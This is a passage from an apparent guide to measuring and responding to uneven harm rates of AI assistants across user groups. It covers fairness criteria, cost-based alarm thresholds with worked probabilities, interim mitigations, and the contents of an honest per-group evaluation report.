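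*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) suggests examining the history behind the groups' different starting points. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues that studying isolated decisions can't reveal structural causes of injustice. For carers, this might mean asking why so many have to take hard medical questions to a chatbot.

Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, show that full adjustment can excuse almost anything. In their example, every defendant in one group has a 51% chance of reoffending and every defendant in another has a 49% chance. A perfectly accurate tool that labels anyone above 50% as high-risk would wrongly label everyone in the first group who would not reoffend, and nobody in the second. They would allow a gap only in proportion to the difference in risk:

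gap in false-positive rates ≤ λ × difference in risk

λ = (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative) ÷ cost of the imbalance between groups

If the three costs are equal, λ is 2, so a two-point difference in risk justifies a gap of at most four points, not 100. People still have to choose the costs, but must do so openly.

The cause of a gap matters most for choosing a repair. Carers need an assistant that handles hard questions better, while dialect speakers need one that understands their dialect. Both groups are being hurt in the meantime, so both should be protected whatever the cause.

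### Absolute harm and relative gaps

A group can have the same harm rate as everyone else and still be harmed unacceptably often. If an assistant gives dangerous advice in 30% of crisis conversations with every group, comparing the groups will show no difference. A relative measure can also make a small increase look large, since a rise from one harm per million conversations to two is a doubling.

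A developer who only tries to close gaps may close them by making the system worse for everyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this *levelling down*. They compare it to Jackson, Mississippi, closing all its public swimming pools when it was ordered to desegregate them. The table shows how the choice between three versions of an assistant depends on the goal.

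| Version | Harm rate, other users | Harm rate, 1% group | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 12% | 8 points | 4.1% |
| B | 12% | 12% | 0 points | 12.0% |
| C | 5% | 9% | 4 points | 5.0% |

A has the best average and B has the smallest gap between groups. C has the best result for the worst-off group, so it is the choice under what philosophers call the *maximin* rule. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) states this rule formally, along with *sufficientarianism*, which requires every group to reach a minimum standard. If that standard were a limit of 6% for each group, the developer could not release any of the three.

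Mittelstadt and colleagues favour such limits, which they call minimum rate constraints. These constraints allow a developer to make the system worse for one group only if this is necessary to help another. In a test on census income data, the usual method of equalising rates of favourable predictions raised the rate for women but lowered it for men. Their approach raised the rate for women and left men's unchanged, with some loss of overall accuracy.

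Someone must still set the limit on acceptable harm. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) points out that developers and stakeholders already have to agree on acceptable overall levels, such as how many early cancers a screening model may miss, and could do the same for each group. The limit should apply to the share of members harmed, because an average can hide harm to most of a group. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) describes a group in which 95% of people have slightly too little to survive and 5% have so much that the group's average is still enough to survive on.

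### Setting an alarm threshold from costs

The usual 5% significance level takes no account of how bad a mistake would be. To include this, let p be the probability that the group really is being harmed, M the cost of missing the harm and F the cost of a false alarm. Ignoring the evidence has an expected cost of p × M, and acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Acting is better when:

p > F / (F + M)

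If missing the harm is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. M should include only the harm that acting would prevent.

To estimate p, the evaluator needs a starting estimate and some data. In the table below, 2% of groups have a harm rate of 20% and the rest have the normal 5%. The evaluator has 20 independent conversations from one group. If three are harmful, that result is about 3.4 times as likely at the higher rate as at the normal one, which raises the odds of a problem from 1 to 49 to about 3.4 to 49, or a probability of about 7%.

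| Harmful conversations out of 20 | Chance of at least this many at the normal rate | Probability that the group is being harmed | Act if the harm is moderate (threshold 20%)? | Act if the harm is severe (threshold 5%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 1.5% | No | No |
| 3 | 8% | 7% | No | Yes |
| 4 | 1.6% | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.3% | 61% | Yes | Yes |

Three harmful conversations are not statistically significant, and the group is probably fine. The evaluator should still act if the harm is severe, because acting unnecessarily 93% of the time does less damage than ignoring a real problem the other 7%. The evidence needed also depends on the share of groups estimated to have such a problem before seeing the data. If that share were 10%, two harmful conversations would be enough to justify acting.

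### Interim steps

A developer can begin with the responses that take the least effort and disrupt users least, then move to others as evidence accumulates. Reading another 50 of the group's conversations takes so little time that almost any suspicion justifies it. The developer could next send the riskiest conversations to a more cautious model or a human reviewer. Switching off a feature or restoring the previous version disrupts users more, so it requires a higher probability of harm, unless the harm could be fatal.

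Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest two other steps for systems that perform badly for a disadvantaged group: delaying deployment, and giving the group extra follow-up, such as more frequent cancer screening. The follow-up has to come with the money and staff to provide it.

Interim steps can also cause harm, especially through needless refusals. The developer should therefore count needless refusals as well as dangerous replies, and set a date for reviewing each restriction. Otherwise a temporary restriction could leave the group with permanently worse service.

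The lasting fix depends on what caused the disparity. *CIPHER* (2026) argues that adding artificial training data in bulk is not enough, because different causes need different interventions. If the cause is still unknown, collecting more real cases from the group usually helps most, since they can be used both to find the cause and to fix it.

### What an honest report contains

A report should let readers tell a safe group from one that the evaluator barely tested. For each group, it should state the number of cases, the harm rate with its confidence interval, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect, and how the evaluator established membership. Here is an invented example in which other users have a harm rate of 5%:

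| Group | Cases | Harm rate (95% interval) | Smallest detectable difference | How membership was established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish speakers | 1,000 | 5% (3.8% to 6.5%) | 2.3 points | Language of the messages |
| People in debt | 100 | 8% (4% to 15%) | 10 points | Inferred from conversations; 90% of checked labels correct |
| Users under 18 | 50 | 0% (upper bound 5.8%) | 16 points | Survey answers |
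| People in crisis who only hint at it | None | Not assessed | Not assessed | No reliable method |

(Each conversation comes from a different person, and the comparison group is very large.)

From the fourth column, readers can see that 50 harmless conversations are weak evidence that the under-18s are safe.

The report should also define the harm, state who judged it, and give both raw and adjusted rates with the reasons for each adjustment. It should show which groups the evaluator chose in advance and which came from a search. The table should also include groups that the evaluator merged, dropped because they were too small, or could not identify, with a count where one exists.
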